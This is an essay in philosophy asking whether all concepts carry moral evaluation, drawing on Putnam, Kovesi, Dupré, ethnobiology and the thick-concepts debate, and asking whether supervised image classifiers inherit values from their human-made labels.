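# Whether moral judgment is part of every concept, and what follows for classifiers trained on human categories

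## The claim and the distinctions it needs

Some philosophers hold that moral judgment is part of every act of recognition, so that nobody sorts a thing into a kind without also valuing it in some way. The thesis belongs to an old debate about facts and values, but it also bears on software. Engineers now train programs to sort pictures into categories that people created, which raises the question of whether any value judgments carry over to the programs.

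The claim is easy to believe about a word like *cruel*, but harder with more ordinary concepts. A person on a boat sees a mottled whale with a long spiral tusk and judges that it is a narwhal. A person on a street sees a metal plate on a post and judges that it is a parking sign. If the claim is right, both judgments involve cultural and moral valuation, even if the person doesn't notice it.

Nietzsche gave an early, blunt version of the claim in *The Gay Science* (1882): "All experiences are moral experiences, even in the realm of sense perception." He reasoned that people build each new image out of earlier experiences, and that how they do it depends on how honest and just they are. According to *Moral Perception Beyond Supervenience* (Panizza, 2019), the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch similarly thought that virtually all concepts both describe the world and express the sensibility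 of the people who use them. *Moral Perception, Thick Concepts and Perspectivalism* (Bergqvist, 2018) attributes to both thinkers the view that perceptual experience itself can carry value, and not only the verdict that follows it, because people's concepts shape what they experience.

Murdoch's version is weaker than the claim about narwhals in two ways. "Virtually all" allows exceptions, and expressing a sensibility is less than passing a moral judgment. Her best-known example also favors her view, because it involves one person judging another's character. A mother-in-law who has long thought her daughter-in-law "vulgar" looks again and finds her "refreshingly simple". Extending the point to a concept like narwhal takes further argument.

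### Concepts and what they apply to

A concept is what a thinker uses to group things as one kind and to reason about that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts. Someone who recognises a bird can draw on what they already know about birds and expect it to fly off. According to Shea's *Concepts at the Interface* (2024), the knowledge behind a concept includes remembered facts, mental images, and a sense of how a thing is likely to make one feel.

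The extension of a concept is the set of things it applies to. The extension of *narwhal* is all narwhals, including those nobody will ever see. A tourist who calls a beluga a narwhal is mistaken, and the mistake does not add the beluga to the extension.

Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, distinguishes a *concept*, the mental representation that refers to things in the world, from the *conceptions* that go with it. Conceptions are the information a thinker uses to sort and reason, such as typical features, remembered examples, small theories, feelings and evaluations. They can be badly wrong without changing what the concept refers to. A patient may believe that arthritis occurs in muscles, but the belief is an error because the patient's concept still refers to inflammation of the joints. Similarly, one person's conception of narwhals may consist largely of tender feelings and another's of hunting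 lore, but both are thinking about the same animals. Anyone who finds value "in a concept" therefore has to specify whether the value is in what the concept refers to or in someone's conception of it.

### Kinds of value

To make an evaluative judgment is to say or imply that something is good or bad in some way. Moral evaluation is one kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives examples of others: *imprudent* is a practical evaluation, *gullible* an epistemic one (it concerns how well someone forms beliefs), and *banal* an aesthetic one. "This is a good knife" evaluates how well the knife cuts, regardless of its owner's morals.

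The same entry lists *wombat*, *gold*, *square* and *beer* as examples of purely descriptive terms, and *narwhal* would fit the list. But the list cannot refute a philosopher who thinks that *narwhal* is secretly evaluative, because that philosopher will think the same of *wombat*. According to the entry, there may be no neutral way to define the descriptive beyond a long list of terms that people would generally put on the "is" side of the line between "is" and "ought", and that line may be blurred.

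Cultural content is also distinct from evaluation. Philosophers' use of the word "thick" for concepts seems to go back to Gilbert Ryle and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who wrote of "thick descriptions" of human activity. Such descriptions include purposes and, for Geertz, local significance, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they need not evaluate anything. To recognise a parking sign, for example, a person has to know about cars, kerbs and authorities that regulate the use of streets. Somebody could know all of that and have no opinion on whether the sign, or the regulation, is good.

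Proving that a concept carries one kind of value does not prove that it carries another. The concept of a parking sign is cultural if some society lacks it, and it has practical value if drivers have it because they need somewhere to park, but neither fact implies that the concept includes moral judgment.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam presents a harder case. In a 1982 essay, available on the website INTERS as *Beyond the Fact/Value Dichotomy*, he argued that coherence and simplicity are themselves values, because calling a theory coherent, simple and explanatory is, in the right setting, saying that one ought to accept it. On this view, the person on the boat relies on values too, since "narwhal" is the judgment that fits best with everything else in sight. These values are epistemic, though Putnam tried to bring them closer to ethics by arguing that they get their authority from an idea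 of human flourishing. If he is right, there is an ethical reason to form beliefs well, but that is still not a moral evaluation of narwhals, or of this narwhal.

### The fact-value distinction

The fact-value distinction separates statements of how things are from statements of what is good, bad or required. It is usually paired with Hume's Law, the principle that no non-trivial valid argument leads from purely non-evaluative premises to an evaluative conclusion. Bergström (2002), in *Putnam on the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, illustrates the distinction with two sentences, "Smoking causes cancer" and "Smoking ought to be made a criminal offence". Some statements, such as "Bill Clinton is a good president", have both factual and evaluative content, and Bergström proposes to count any statement with evaluative content as evaluative. If every concept had moral content, this convention would leave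 no purely factual statements, because every statement uses concepts.

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam claimed that facts presuppose values, so that "a being with no values would have no facts either." His example was an ordinary sentence, "The cat is on the mat". He argued that people have the category *cat* because they find the division between animals and other things significant and care which species an animal belongs to. They have *mat* because they care about artifacts and their purposes, and *on* because spatial relations interest them.

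Bergström's reply rests mainly on a distinction between two senses of "presuppose". It could mean that people's values causally influence which statements they accept, or that the statements cannot be true unless certain value judgments are true. Putnam's observations about scientific practice support only the causal claim. If smoking causes cancer, it does so because of how bodies are built, not because anyone ought to prefer coherent theories. Bergström adds that a child can say "That's a dog", and be right, with no knowledge of scientific practice. This counts against the claim that statements presuppose the values of scientific inquiry, but it doesn't answer Putnam's cat example, since the child got the category *dog* from adults who had an interest in dogs.

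Bergström reconstructs and resists a shorter argument from Putnam's views to the conclusion that every statement is evaluative. Putnam at that time took a true statement to be one that people would be justified in accepting under ideal conditions. Being justified in accepting a statement means that one ought to accept it, and "That is a narwhal" is equivalent to "It is true that that is a narwhal". So "That is a narwhal" is equivalent to a statement about what people ought to accept, and the same goes for every other statement. Bergström thinks a defender of the fact-value distinction should block the argument by denying that a statement is equivalent to the claim that it is true, for any theory that makes truth evaluative. Putnam had abandoned his earlier theory of truth by 1994. But even if every step were sound, the "ought" in the conclusion would be epistemic rather than moral.

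*A split path to a single unified truth*, a Times Higher Education review of one of Putnam's later books, describes his aim as undermining the dichotomy between fact and value while keeping the distinction. On this view, some claims are more factual than others, though factual claims typically have an evaluative element.

### Four readings of the claim

"Recognition carries moral valuation" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them often turns up in support of another.

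On the *selection reading*, values determine which categories people form. This is true if a full explanation of why people have the concept *narwhal*, but no concept for animals first sighted on a Tuesday, has to mention what people care about. Putnam's cat is one example. Another is a category that Shea borrows from the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, "things to sell at a garage sale", which a person puts together when moving house. Values can select a concept in this way without becoming part of its meaning. The person's purpose creates the garage-sale category, but putting a lamp in it is not a moral judgment about the lamp.

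The strongest reading, the *content reading*, is that a moral evaluation is part of what every concept means. If this is true, anyone who sincerely applies a concept while withholding all moral evaluation is contradicting themselves or missing part of the meaning. That seems right for *cruel*, a standard example of a thick concept, one that seems both to describe and to evaluate. But a defender of the content reading must also explain what someone has misunderstood when they say, "That's a narwhal, and I have no view about whether that is good or bad." Because the reading covers every concept, a single concept with no moral content would refute it.

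On the *application reading*, values affect when people judge that a concept applies. This reading is true if people would judge the same evidence differently once their stakes or their approval changed. For example, two drivers might look at a badly faded plate, and the one who has already parked under it might be readier to decide that it is an old advertisement. Both drivers mean the same thing by "parking sign", which allows them to disagree about whether the plate is one. Values affect how they apply the concept, but not its content. This is again the distinction Bergström draws for scientific theories.

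On the *response reading*, every act of recognition, however dull, has some valence, meaning that it feels pleasant or unpleasant to some degree. Shea's account gives this reading some support, since he allows that a negative emotional response can be part of what a thinker stores with a concept. But he counts such responses among the conceptions, which do not straightforwardly fix what a concept refers to. A driver with three unpaid fines may feel dread at the sight of a parking sign while her neighbour feels nothing, yet they have recognised the same sign. Her dread also isn't moral disapproval. Moral judgment can occur without feeling too, as when a tired magistrate sincerely finds that an act was cruel but feels nothing.

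### How an image classifier is built

A supervised image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a category from a fixed list. "Supervised" means that its builders fit it to examples that people have already labeled.

The builders begin with the label set, the list of categories the classifier may assign. A very small one might be *narwhal*, *beluga*, *dolphin* and *parking sign*. The program represents these only as positions one to four, with the words included for people to read. Annotators then create the annotated examples by looking at a large number of pictures and assigning each one a label from the list.

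The classifier is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a picture as a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness of each point, and produces one score for each label. Suppose a new picture of a narwhal gets the scores 4.0 for *narwhal*, 2.5 for *beluga*, 1.0 for *dolphin* and −2.0 for *parking sign*. A standard formula turns these scores into positive shares that add up to one by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then dividing each result by their total. The shares are about 0.784, 0.175, 0.039 and 0.002.

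The loss function measures how far this output is from the annotator's answer. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the share that went to the annotator's label. If the annotator wrote "narwhal", the loss is −ln 0.784, or about 0.24. If the annotator wrote "beluga", perhaps by mistake, the loss for the same output is −ln 0.175, or about 1.74. During training, a computer works out which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this over the whole collection of examples many times. The loss depends on the annotator's label and not on the reasons for it, so a whale enthusiast and a bored student who both write "narwhal" have the same effect.

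After training, the builders freeze the weights. The program then computes four scores for each new picture and, in the simplest arrangement, reports the label with the highest score.

### The inheritance argument

People drew up the label set, and people supplied the answers. It is natural to suppose that whatever was in their concepts has passed into the machine. Written out, the argument is short:

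1. Human concepts contain moral judgment.
2. Engineers train the classifier on human categories.
3. So the classifier's outputs contain moral judgment.

Premise 2 is true of any classifier built in the way just described. Premise 1 means something different on each of the four readings, and "contain" must have the same sense in premise 1 and the conclusion. Even then, reaching 3 requires a further premise about what gives a classifier's output its meaning.

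## Choosing which kinds to name: the narwhal

The selection reading is the easiest of the four to believe. There are far more possible groupings than anyone has words for, and people seem to name the ones that matter to them. It is less clear whether values only determine which of nature's divisions people notice, or also determine where those divisions fall.

### Concepts as tools

William James defended a strong version of the selection reading in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). While he is writing, he thinks of the paper in front of him as a surface to write on. If he needed a fire and had nothing else to burn, he would think of it as fuel. It is also an American thing, and a thing some distance east of a certain stone in his neighbour's field. James thought none of these descriptions gives the paper's real essence, and that the property people call essential reflects their purposes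 more than it reflects the thing.

The example supports a weaker claim than James wanted. His purpose determines which property of the paper he attends to, but the paper is flammable whether or not anyone needs a fire.

Kovesi works out a similar idea in more detail in *Moral Notions* (2004, first published in 1967). He borrows two terms from Aristotle. The *matter* of a table is everything that can vary while the thing remains a table, such as its shape, its material and the number of its legs. The *form* is whatever explains why people call such different objects tables and refuse the word to others. For tables, this is the need of people sitting with their knees bent for a flat surface at a convenient height, where they can write or put down cups. Kovesi thinks that without this need there would be no tables, and that nobody can understand the notion of a table without understanding the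 need.

He gives *murder* the same analysis. A murderer can use a knife, poison or a cliff, and no list of methods will ever be complete. All of these are murder because someone intentionally takes an innocent life for personal gain or satisfaction. A defendant can't escape conviction by showing that his method is unlike that of any earlier murder. The Australian ethics association AAPAE's *Julius Kovesi on concepts and moral philosophy* sums up the form of a concept as "the reason why we have the concept".

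Kovesi uses the parallel to correct a mistake about where evaluation comes in. Hume had asked his readers to examine a wilful murder and look for the vice in it, expecting them to find only motives, actions and feelings. Kovesi replies that by Hume's method they wouldn't find the murder either, only a length of steel moving into a space that another man occupies. They wouldn't find any tables, since "being a table" is not a visible quality in the way that yellow is. So the gap between what people perceive and what they judge a thing to be is not a gap between fact and value. When the person on the boat sees a mottled shape and a tusk and judges that it is a narwhal, she goes beyond appearances, but that alone doesn't make her judgment an evaluation.

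Kovesi distinguishes moral concepts from others by the kind of reason people have for grouping things. People have the concept *table* because they want to furnish rooms, sell furniture and write inventories, and they have *murder* and *cheating* because they want to blame, excuse or discourage. Both kinds of concept depend on needs and wants, so he denies that evaluation is "an icing on a cake of hard facts". But he also lists *gardening*, *driving* and *having a bath* as notions that are not moral. If he is right, the selection reading holds very widely and the content reading is false.

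Ewin points out in *Kovesi's Moral Point of View* that Kovesi refuses to explain what the moral point of view is. Kovesi's theory therefore can't settle a disputed case, because it gives no independent way to tell a moral reason for grouping things from any other reason. It still requires anyone who thinks *narwhal* is a moral concept to say what people wanted to blame, excuse or discourage when they formed it.

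### One animal, several classifications

A school photographer sorts children by height, and the school cook sorts them by what they can eat. The two sortings produce different groups, and neither is the correct one. Taylor (2019), in *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears*, uses this example to introduce an interest-relative view of classification, on which different interests call for different groupings and a grouping is legitimate if it is useful for the interest behind it.

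Biologists are in the same position as the cook and the photographer. Some Alaskan islands have bears that descend from female polar bears and male brown bears and can breed with either. One common definition of a species, a set of populations that can exchange genes, groups the island bears with both brown bears and polar bears. Another, a group of lineages that share an ecological niche, groups them only with brown bears. A biologist who wants to know how bears with brown fur came to have the mitochondrial DNA of polar bears needs the wider group, because they inherited it from female polar bears. A biologist studying how bears adapt to a frozen sea needs a group that excludes the island bears. Taylor cites two catalogues that each list 32 species concepts, and neither is presented as complete.

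Some classifications are still better than others. Taylor rejects a system if it fails to serve its own purpose, or if a rival serves that purpose better. Astrologers count the Sun and the Moon as planets to predict people's lives, and the system fails because no grouping of celestial bodies would help with that. An interest gives a category its purpose, but whether the category serves that purpose depends on what the world is like.

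In *Are Whales Fish?*, the philosopher of science John Dupré argues that ordinary speakers and scientists classify living things for largely independent purposes. In ordinary English, dolphins are too small to count as whales, although toothed whales are more closely related to dolphins than to baleen whales. The dictionary definition of a fish as a cold-blooded vertebrate with gills doesn't fit every fish. Some tuna keep their bodies as much as 20 degrees warmer than the water around them, and one lungfish gets only 10 percent of its oxygen through its gills.

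Dupré thinks whales could be both mammals and fish, so he rejects the inference children are taught, that whales are not fish because they are mammals. He still concedes that whales are not fish *now*, because almost every educated speaker refuses to call them fish, and he thinks nothing else could settle the meaning of an everyday word.

Dupré also considers whether people stopped classing whales as fish for a moral reason, but he rejects this explanation because the change came long before many people minded eating whales. Many people who would happily eat a tuna sandwich would be outraged to be offered a whale steak, and they think of whales as intelligent and fish as stupid. If this concern had changed the classification, it would be a clear case of moral values selecting a category. For want of a better explanation, Dupré concludes that people were deferring to science on a question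 that science had not answered.

Taylor goes further and recommends giving up the category of fish. Most biologists now group animals above the species level into clades, each made up of an ancestor and all of its descendants. Fish are not a clade, because the category excludes land vertebrates, which descend from fish. Taylor finds no other biological purpose that the category serves better than clades do. He also argues that it was never useful to whalers, who only needed to know about whales. His recommendation seems premature, because whalers are not the only people who deal with sea animals, and he says himself that he has not examined every possible use. A court in New York had to consider another use of the category.

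### Whale oil in court

New York State had passed a law to protect buyers from contaminated oil. Inspectors had to gauge, inspect and brand all fish oil sold in New York, and could impose a penalty of $25 on every uninspected barrel. According to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*, Samuel Judd bought three uninspected barrels of whale oil, and the inspector James Maurice sued him for the penalty. Judd answered that a whale is not a fish.

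Judd had the better scientist, Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history and former senator. Mitchill testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man" and that only politicians and lawyers still pretended otherwise. Maurice's lawyers argued from common usage and from scripture. The jury took 15 minutes to find for Maurice. Judd asked for a new trial, but before the judge ruled, the legislature limited inspection to fish liver oil. The judge denied the request because he took the change as a sign that the old law had covered whale oil.

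The jury had to decide what "fish oil" covered in a law about adulterated goods, and a buyer can be cheated with whale oil as easily as with cod oil. Dupré and Taylor would both say that its verdict was not a zoological error. The law had a moral purpose in a broad sense, which was to stop people from selling bad oil to the public. That purpose explains why the law grouped the oils together, but a juror who voted for Maurice was not judging whales, or even whale oil, to be good or bad. Saying "this barrel contains fish oil" still does not criticize the barrel.

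### The cassowary

Values played a more direct part in a case from New Guinea. In a 1967 article, the anthropologist Ralph Bulmer asked why the Karam (now usually spelled Kalam), a people of the highlands, do not class the cassowary as a bird. They have one term for birds and bats together and a separate term for cassowaries. Part of the explanation is that a cassowary doesn't look much like other birds. It is very large, can't fly, and has feathers that resemble hair. But Bulmer concluded that the cassowary has its own category partly because of its special relation to human beings in Karam thought. Karam hunters followed special rules when they killed a cassowary, and people kept the animal apart from their taro crops and thought of it as something like a relative.

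Rules about how to kill a near-relative are moral rules, or close to it, so the cassowary may be the best animal example for the selection reading. It is not an example of the content reading, because Bulmer could learn which animals the Karam term covers without adopting any of the rules. A Karam who gave up the rules could presumably still tell cassowaries from other animals as easily.

Bulmer also found that culture strongly influenced the Karam's broad groups, such as the one that includes bats but not cassowaries. But their narrowest groups, the kinds of animal that a hunter meets in the forest, mostly matched those of zoologists.

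### Agreement about species

Other field workers found the same match. The ornithologist Ernst Mayr reported that people in the Arfak Mountains of New Guinea had 136 names for the 137 bird species he distinguished there. Jared Diamond, who worked with the Fore in the eastern highlands in the 1960s, counted 110 Fore names for 120 species. The Fore and the Western ornithologists developed their classifications independently and for different purposes. If people could draw the boundaries anywhere their values led them, agreement this close would be a remarkable coincidence.

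A defender of the selection reading could answer that the purposes weren't so different, since hunters and museum collectors both have to find birds and shoot them. But in a study published in 1987, the anthropologist James Boster had American university students sort preserved specimens of South American birds by how similar they looked. He compared the results with scientific classification and with the way two peoples of the Peruvian Amazon, the Aguaruna and the Huambisa, grouped the birds. The students didn't know the birds and had never hunted them, but their groupings resembled those of both the scientists and the Amazonian peoples. Shared practical purposes can't explain that resemblance, which leaves the birds themselves and the eyes and brains that all humans share.

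The agreement is looser for plants than for birds. Birds are conspicuous, and the species in one valley are usually distinct because they don't interbreed. The anthropologist Brent Berlin and his colleagues found that Tzeltal speakers in southern Mexico make fine distinctions among the plants they cultivate and tend to lump together those they have little use for. This selection affects how finely people divide a region of nature. Berlin still came to believe that people everywhere recognise much the same basic kinds of plants and animals, whether or not those kinds are useful to them.

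People agree most closely on categories at the level of *narwhal*. Purposes and customs have more influence on broader categories such as *whale* and *fish*, which is probably why people can argue about whether a whale is a fish but hardly ever about whether a narwhal is a beluga.

### Natural kinds

A natural kind is a grouping that reflects real shared structure or causes and not only human interests. Richard Boyd's account suits living things well because it doesn't require every member of a kind to share some defining property. On his view, a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together. Narwhals have mottled skin, live in Arctic waters and often have a tusk. These traits go together because narwhals breed with each other and pass on their genes. Most females have no tusk but are still narwhals.

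Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that speakers use samples to fix what words for such kinds, like *tiger* or *gold*, refer to. The word then applies to whatever has the same underlying nature, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is. Putnam imagined a distant planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. He held that the liquid is not water, regardless of what people there call it or how much they enjoy it. If *narwhal* works the same way, that explains why people with very different conceptions of narwhals still refer to the same animals.

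Kripke applied this to whales and reached the opposite conclusion to Dupré. He thought a biologist who denies that whales are fish is correcting the layman, not changing the meaning of the word. He would be right if people had always used *fish* to refer to an underlying nature that salmon and sharks share. But Dupré's evidence suggests there is no such nature, or at least none that cows and people lack. Kripke's account therefore seems wrong for *fish*, although it seems right for *narwhal*.

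Neither account removes human interests completely. Any sample narwhal is also a toothed whale, a mammal and an animal, so pointing at it does not settle which of these kinds the new word names. Something about the speaker must settle that, plausibly an interest in one level of similarity over another. Boyd likewise thought that what investigators are trying to explain partly determines which clusters count as kinds. Taylor sees no real conflict here. If natural kinds are the groupings that support the best predictions, anyone interested in prediction has a reason to use them.

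### Alexander and Davis on where to draw boundaries

In 2014 the blogger Scott Alexander published "The Categories Were Made for Man, Not Man for the Categories", which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2019) released as a recording. It begins with people who argue that the Bible is fallible because it calls Jonah's whale a big fish. Alexander replies that the ancient Hebrews would not have been wrong to call a whale a fish even if they had sequenced the genome of every sea creature. He imagines King Solomon with one ministry for water animals and another for land animals, where whales belong to the first because it has the boats. A Ministry of Mammals would have been little use to Solomon, as one reader pointed out in the discussion thread *Are some categories (“whales as mammals”) more useful than others*.

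Alexander uses the whale to introduce his main subject, how to classify transgender people. He argues that the facts do not dictate a single way to draw the boundaries of *man* and *woman*, so people should draw them where they help the people concerned. His argument turns the selection reading into a recommendation to choose boundaries on openly moral grounds.

In *Where to Draw the Boundaries?*, Zack M. Davis (2019) grants part of this. Sailors had good reason to want one word for both salmon and dolphins, because both have fins and a streamlined shape. Someone who hears that an unfamiliar animal is one of these "fish" can predict its shape correctly, but will be wrong if she also predicts that it lays eggs. Davis pictures things as points in a space with one dimension for every property. Dolphins fall in one cluster on the dimensions that matter for swimming and in another on the dimensions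 that mammals share. Values may determine which dimensions a person looks at, but not where the clusters are. Davis writes that a joint in nature is worth marking "because it helps us think about the things we care about".

A small calculation shows what he thinks goes wrong otherwise. Suppose that things called Foos cluster around the values (1, 2, 3) on three properties, and that Quuxes cluster around (2, 4, 6). Someone widens *Foo* to cover both clusters, which are equally large. She then meets a new object and uses only the fact that it is a Foo in the new sense. Her best guess is 3 for the second property, the average of 2 and 4, and 4.5 for the third, the average of 3 and 6. Neither guess fits anything in either cluster. If she still predicts 4 and 6 for a Quux, she must be using the old distinction, whatever she calls the object.

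His other example uses information theory. Suppose two-thirds of all jobs are low in both pay and title, and one-third are high in both. Anyone who knows the title knows the pay, so the title carries about 0.918 bits of information about pay. Now suppose employers, to be kind, give high titles to half of the low-paid jobs. The three resulting combinations of title and pay are equally common, and the information falls to 0.918 + 0.918 − 1.585, or about 0.25 bits. The change makes some workers happier, at least for a while, but makes the titles much less useful to everyone else.

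Alexander and Davis both think that more than one set of categories can be legitimate and that values help to choose among them, but they disagree about which values may count. Davis thinks we may use our values to decide what we want to predict, but shouldn't distort the map for some other purpose. In his view, a political map can leave out all mountains, but a geographic map shouldn't leave out Mount Everest because the mapmaker's sister died there. Alexander allows changes made for other purposes if they do enough good.

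Davis is right that such choices lose information, and his arithmetic is sound. But this doesn't show that the loss always outweighs the benefit, since people use words for more than informing each other. That dispute is about which categories people *ought* to have. Both positions are compatible with the selection reading as an account of the categories people do have.

The dispute returned to sea animals in 2021, when Nate Soares, the director of an AI research institute, argued that *fish* naturally means all creatures that swim. Davis answered in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, and in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* he took up the related objection that ancestry may be only a specialist's interest, and no better a basis for categories than visible features. But common descent gives mammals a great many shared traits, including some that nobody has thought to check, whereas life in the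 water has given dolphins and tuna only a few, mostly ones that help with swimming. A category based on descent is therefore useful to people with very different interests, which may be why it seems less like a choice.

### From the reason for a concept to its meaning

The selection reading is right about a good deal, especially for broad categories. But a concept doesn't necessarily contain the values that led people to form it. The garage-sale category showed this for a practical purpose, and it can also be true when the purpose is moral. Suppose Taylor's cook keeps a list of children with food allergies. Her reason for having the category is moral, because she doesn't want a child to die at lunch. But "this child is allergic to nuts" describes how a child's body reacts to a food. A poisoner with the opposite values would need the same concept and would mean the same thing by it.

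Sometimes the reason for a concept does become part of its meaning. In Kovesi's example, *murder*, the methods have no visible feature in common, so nobody could extend the word to a new method without understanding why they are grouped together. One possible test is whether someone who doesn't know the reason for a concept could still apply it correctly to new cases. They couldn't for *murder*. They probably couldn't for *table* either, at least when the design is unusual, but there they would need to understand a practical need rather than a moral verdict. It seems they could for kinds of animals, since Boster's students grouped birds much as Amazonian hunters did without knowing anything about the hunters' reasons.

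Kovesi might object that *narwhal* must have a form too, since he thinks practically every word has one, apart from those for colours and shapes. Something does have to settle which differences matter. But breeding and descent can mostly settle this for the narwhal, while human needs settle it for the table. Even when a concept does depend on a human point of view, a person can understand that point of view without sharing it. Ewin's example is chess, which not everybody is interested in.

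The history of the narwhal also shows that the concept is separate from the value people place on the animal. Medieval Europeans paid enormous prices for narwhal tusks, which they took for unicorn horns, but had no concept of the narwhal. Today a hunter and an animal-rights campaigner must share the concept to disagree about whether people should kill narwhals.

A defender of the content reading could make a weaker claim, that anyone who uses the word "narwhal" at least implies that narwhals are worth telling apart from other whales. That may be true, but this is a judgment that the distinction is useful, and a person can make the same judgment about tumours or landmines without approving of either.

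*Narwhal* is good evidence against the claim that *every* concept has moral content, but it is little evidence of how many concepts do. It is about as favourable an example as a sceptic could choose, because narwhals are a species with fairly sharp boundaries that don't depend on human convenience. *Weed* would have been a worse choice, because weeds have little in common except that someone doesn't want them where they are. A gardener may well stop calling her dandelions weeds once she grows fond of them, whereas a hunter's fondness for narwhals wouldn't change what he calls them.

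## Evaluation inside the meaning of words

On the content reading, every concept's meaning includes a moral evaluation. *Weed* gives some idea of how this could be true of some words, but ethical words like *cruel* are much better evidence. One way to test the reading is to ask how the meaning of *cruel* comes to include an evaluation, and whether the meaning of *narwhal* could include one in the same way.

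### Thick and thin concepts

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that the world guides how people apply such a concept and that the concept guides what they do. Whether an act is cruel depends on what the act is like, and its cruelty often gives people a reason to prevent it. Thin concepts, such as *good*, *bad*, *right* and *ought*, have much less descriptive content. A woman who says that her landlord did something bad could mean that he kicked her dog or that he accidentally lost her deposit, but if she says that he did something cruel, she cannot mean the accident.

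*Rude* and *lewd* also seem to describe and evaluate. Roughly, rude behaviour causes offence by showing a lack of respect, and lewd behaviour is an overt sexual display. Both words normally convey disapproval, but many people who understand *lewd* don't share it, which makes *lewd* a useful test case.

Everyone in this debate agrees that people who call an act cruel normally condemn it. They disagree about whether the condemnation is part of the word's meaning or only part of how people use it. If it isn't part of the meaning, the content reading is wrong about *cruel*, which looked like its best example.

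### Foot's inference and Hare's reply

In 1958 Philippa Foot used *rude* to attack Hume's Law, by trying to derive an evaluation from a plain description. Her inference has a single premise:

1. This remark causes offence by indicating lack of respect.
2. So this remark is rude.

The premise is a description of what the remark conveyed and how people took it. Foot thought that anyone who accepts the premise but denies that the remark is rude is being inconsistent, because of what *rude* means. But calling a remark rude condemns it, much as calling it bad does, so the description entails an evaluation. If Foot is right, people can commit themselves to evaluations without using any evaluative word, and a defender of the content reading might hope that this also happens when someone describes a whale.

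Foot's main target, R. M. Hare, replied in 1963 that arguments of this form prove too much. His own examples were ethnic slurs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rebuilds the reply with thick terms whose values some people reject:

1. This dance is an overt sexual display.
2. So this dance is lewd.
3. So this dance is bad in a certain way.

If both steps hold because of what the words mean, anyone who accepts 1 has to accept 3. But a person can agree that the dance is an overt sexual display and see nothing wrong with it without contradicting herself. At most she has to admit that it is "lewd" in a neutral sense, which she can signal with scare quotes or a tone of voice. The same should apply to *rude*. A satirist can agree that his joke about a dictator caused offence by showing a lack of respect, and deny that it was bad in any way.

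Foot had already answered this. Someone might accept that a fruit is a dried plum but refuse to call it a prune, and it would still be a prune. Similarly, the dance may be lewd even if its admirer dislikes the word.

This answer has a drawback. If an overt sexual display is enough to make a dance lewd, then "lewd" can't also entail "bad", because the admirer accepts that the display is there and consistently denies that the dance is bad. If "lewd" does entail "bad", then an overt sexual display isn't enough to make the dance lewd. Either way, the plain description doesn't entail an evaluation, unless the admirer is contradicting herself after all, and it is hard to see where.

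### McDowell's outsider

Foot and Hare both assumed that someone could write a neutral description of the things people call rude. In a 1981 paper, John McDowell questioned whether value terms have such descriptions. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, explains that McDowell was arguing against Hare and J. L. Mackie, whom he read as holding that people project values onto a world that contains none. On their view, someone who calls an act cruel detects a feature that is there whatever anyone's values are and, separately, takes a negative attitude to it.

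McDowell imagined a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue, and an outsider who doesn't share its outlook. The argument that philosophers usually draw from his discussion goes like this:

1. If a value concept consists of a neutral description that covers exactly the right cases, plus an attitude, then an outsider could learn to apply the concept from the description alone.
2. She could not. To classify new cases as the insiders do, she would have to grasp the point of their evaluation.
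3. So the concept doesn't consist of such a description plus an attitude.

The support for step 2 comes mostly from examples. Margaret Little pointed out that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while a spinal tap hurts but is not cruel. In Simon Kirchin's example, a child desperately wants chocolate. Refusing her may be cruel, but it can be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth, and sharing the chocolate may still be kinder if somebody has just hurt her feelings. Such complications seem endless, so an outsider could memorise every case so far and still not know whether the next one is cruel or kind.

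The underlying claim, which philosophers call *shapelessness*, is that cruel acts have nothing in common, beyond their cruelty, that anyone could state without evaluative language. This is stronger than the claim that no dictionary could define *cruel* in neutral terms. People knew what *water* meant long before they knew that water is H₂O, but samples of water had that composition in common all along. If cruelty is shapeless, studying cruel acts could never reveal a shared neutral property of this kind. McDowell accepted that two acts can't differ in cruelty without differing in some other respect too, but he thought this left open whether someone who ignored the cruelty could find any pattern in the whole list of cruel acts.

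Roberts shows that the argument proves less than many philosophers have thought, who took it to prove that description and evaluation are fused in thick concepts and that no analysis can separate them. On the simplest analysis, an act is *tactful* if it has some fixed set of non-evaluative features, T, and is good because it has T. Hare added that anyone who judges one act good for having T must judge every act with T good. On his version, the outsider could succeed by tracking T, so the argument, if sound, refutes that version.

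But someone could drop Hare's addition and say that whether T makes an act good depends on the context in ways that no rule captures. Or they could say that the meaning of *tactful* specifies only a general sort of feature, such as showing concern for other people's feelings, and that it takes evaluation to pick out which features of that sort make an act good. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka analyse *distributively just* in this second way. A distribution is just if it is good because of some properties it has as a distribution, but the meaning of the word doesn't specify which ones. A socialist and a libertarian could then mean the same thing by *just* and still disagree about which distributions are just. Both analyses divide the concept into description and evaluation, and both predict that the outsider will fail.

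### Väyrynen on why definitions run out

Even if the outsider would fail, evaluation may not be the reason. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, grants that no description people can give in other terms covers everything *cruel* applies to, but argues that the same is true of many non-evaluative words. It may be impossible to say what all painful experiences have in common without using the concept of pain. Philosophers have struggled to define *horse* and *red*. Biologists classify parts of the body by structure, and a structure can keep its role in development when the underlying genes change, so their categories may not match any molecular pattern. The lack of an equivalent in other terms is enough to explain why nobody can list what cruel acts share without using *cruel*, and the word could lack an equivalent whether or not it is evaluative.

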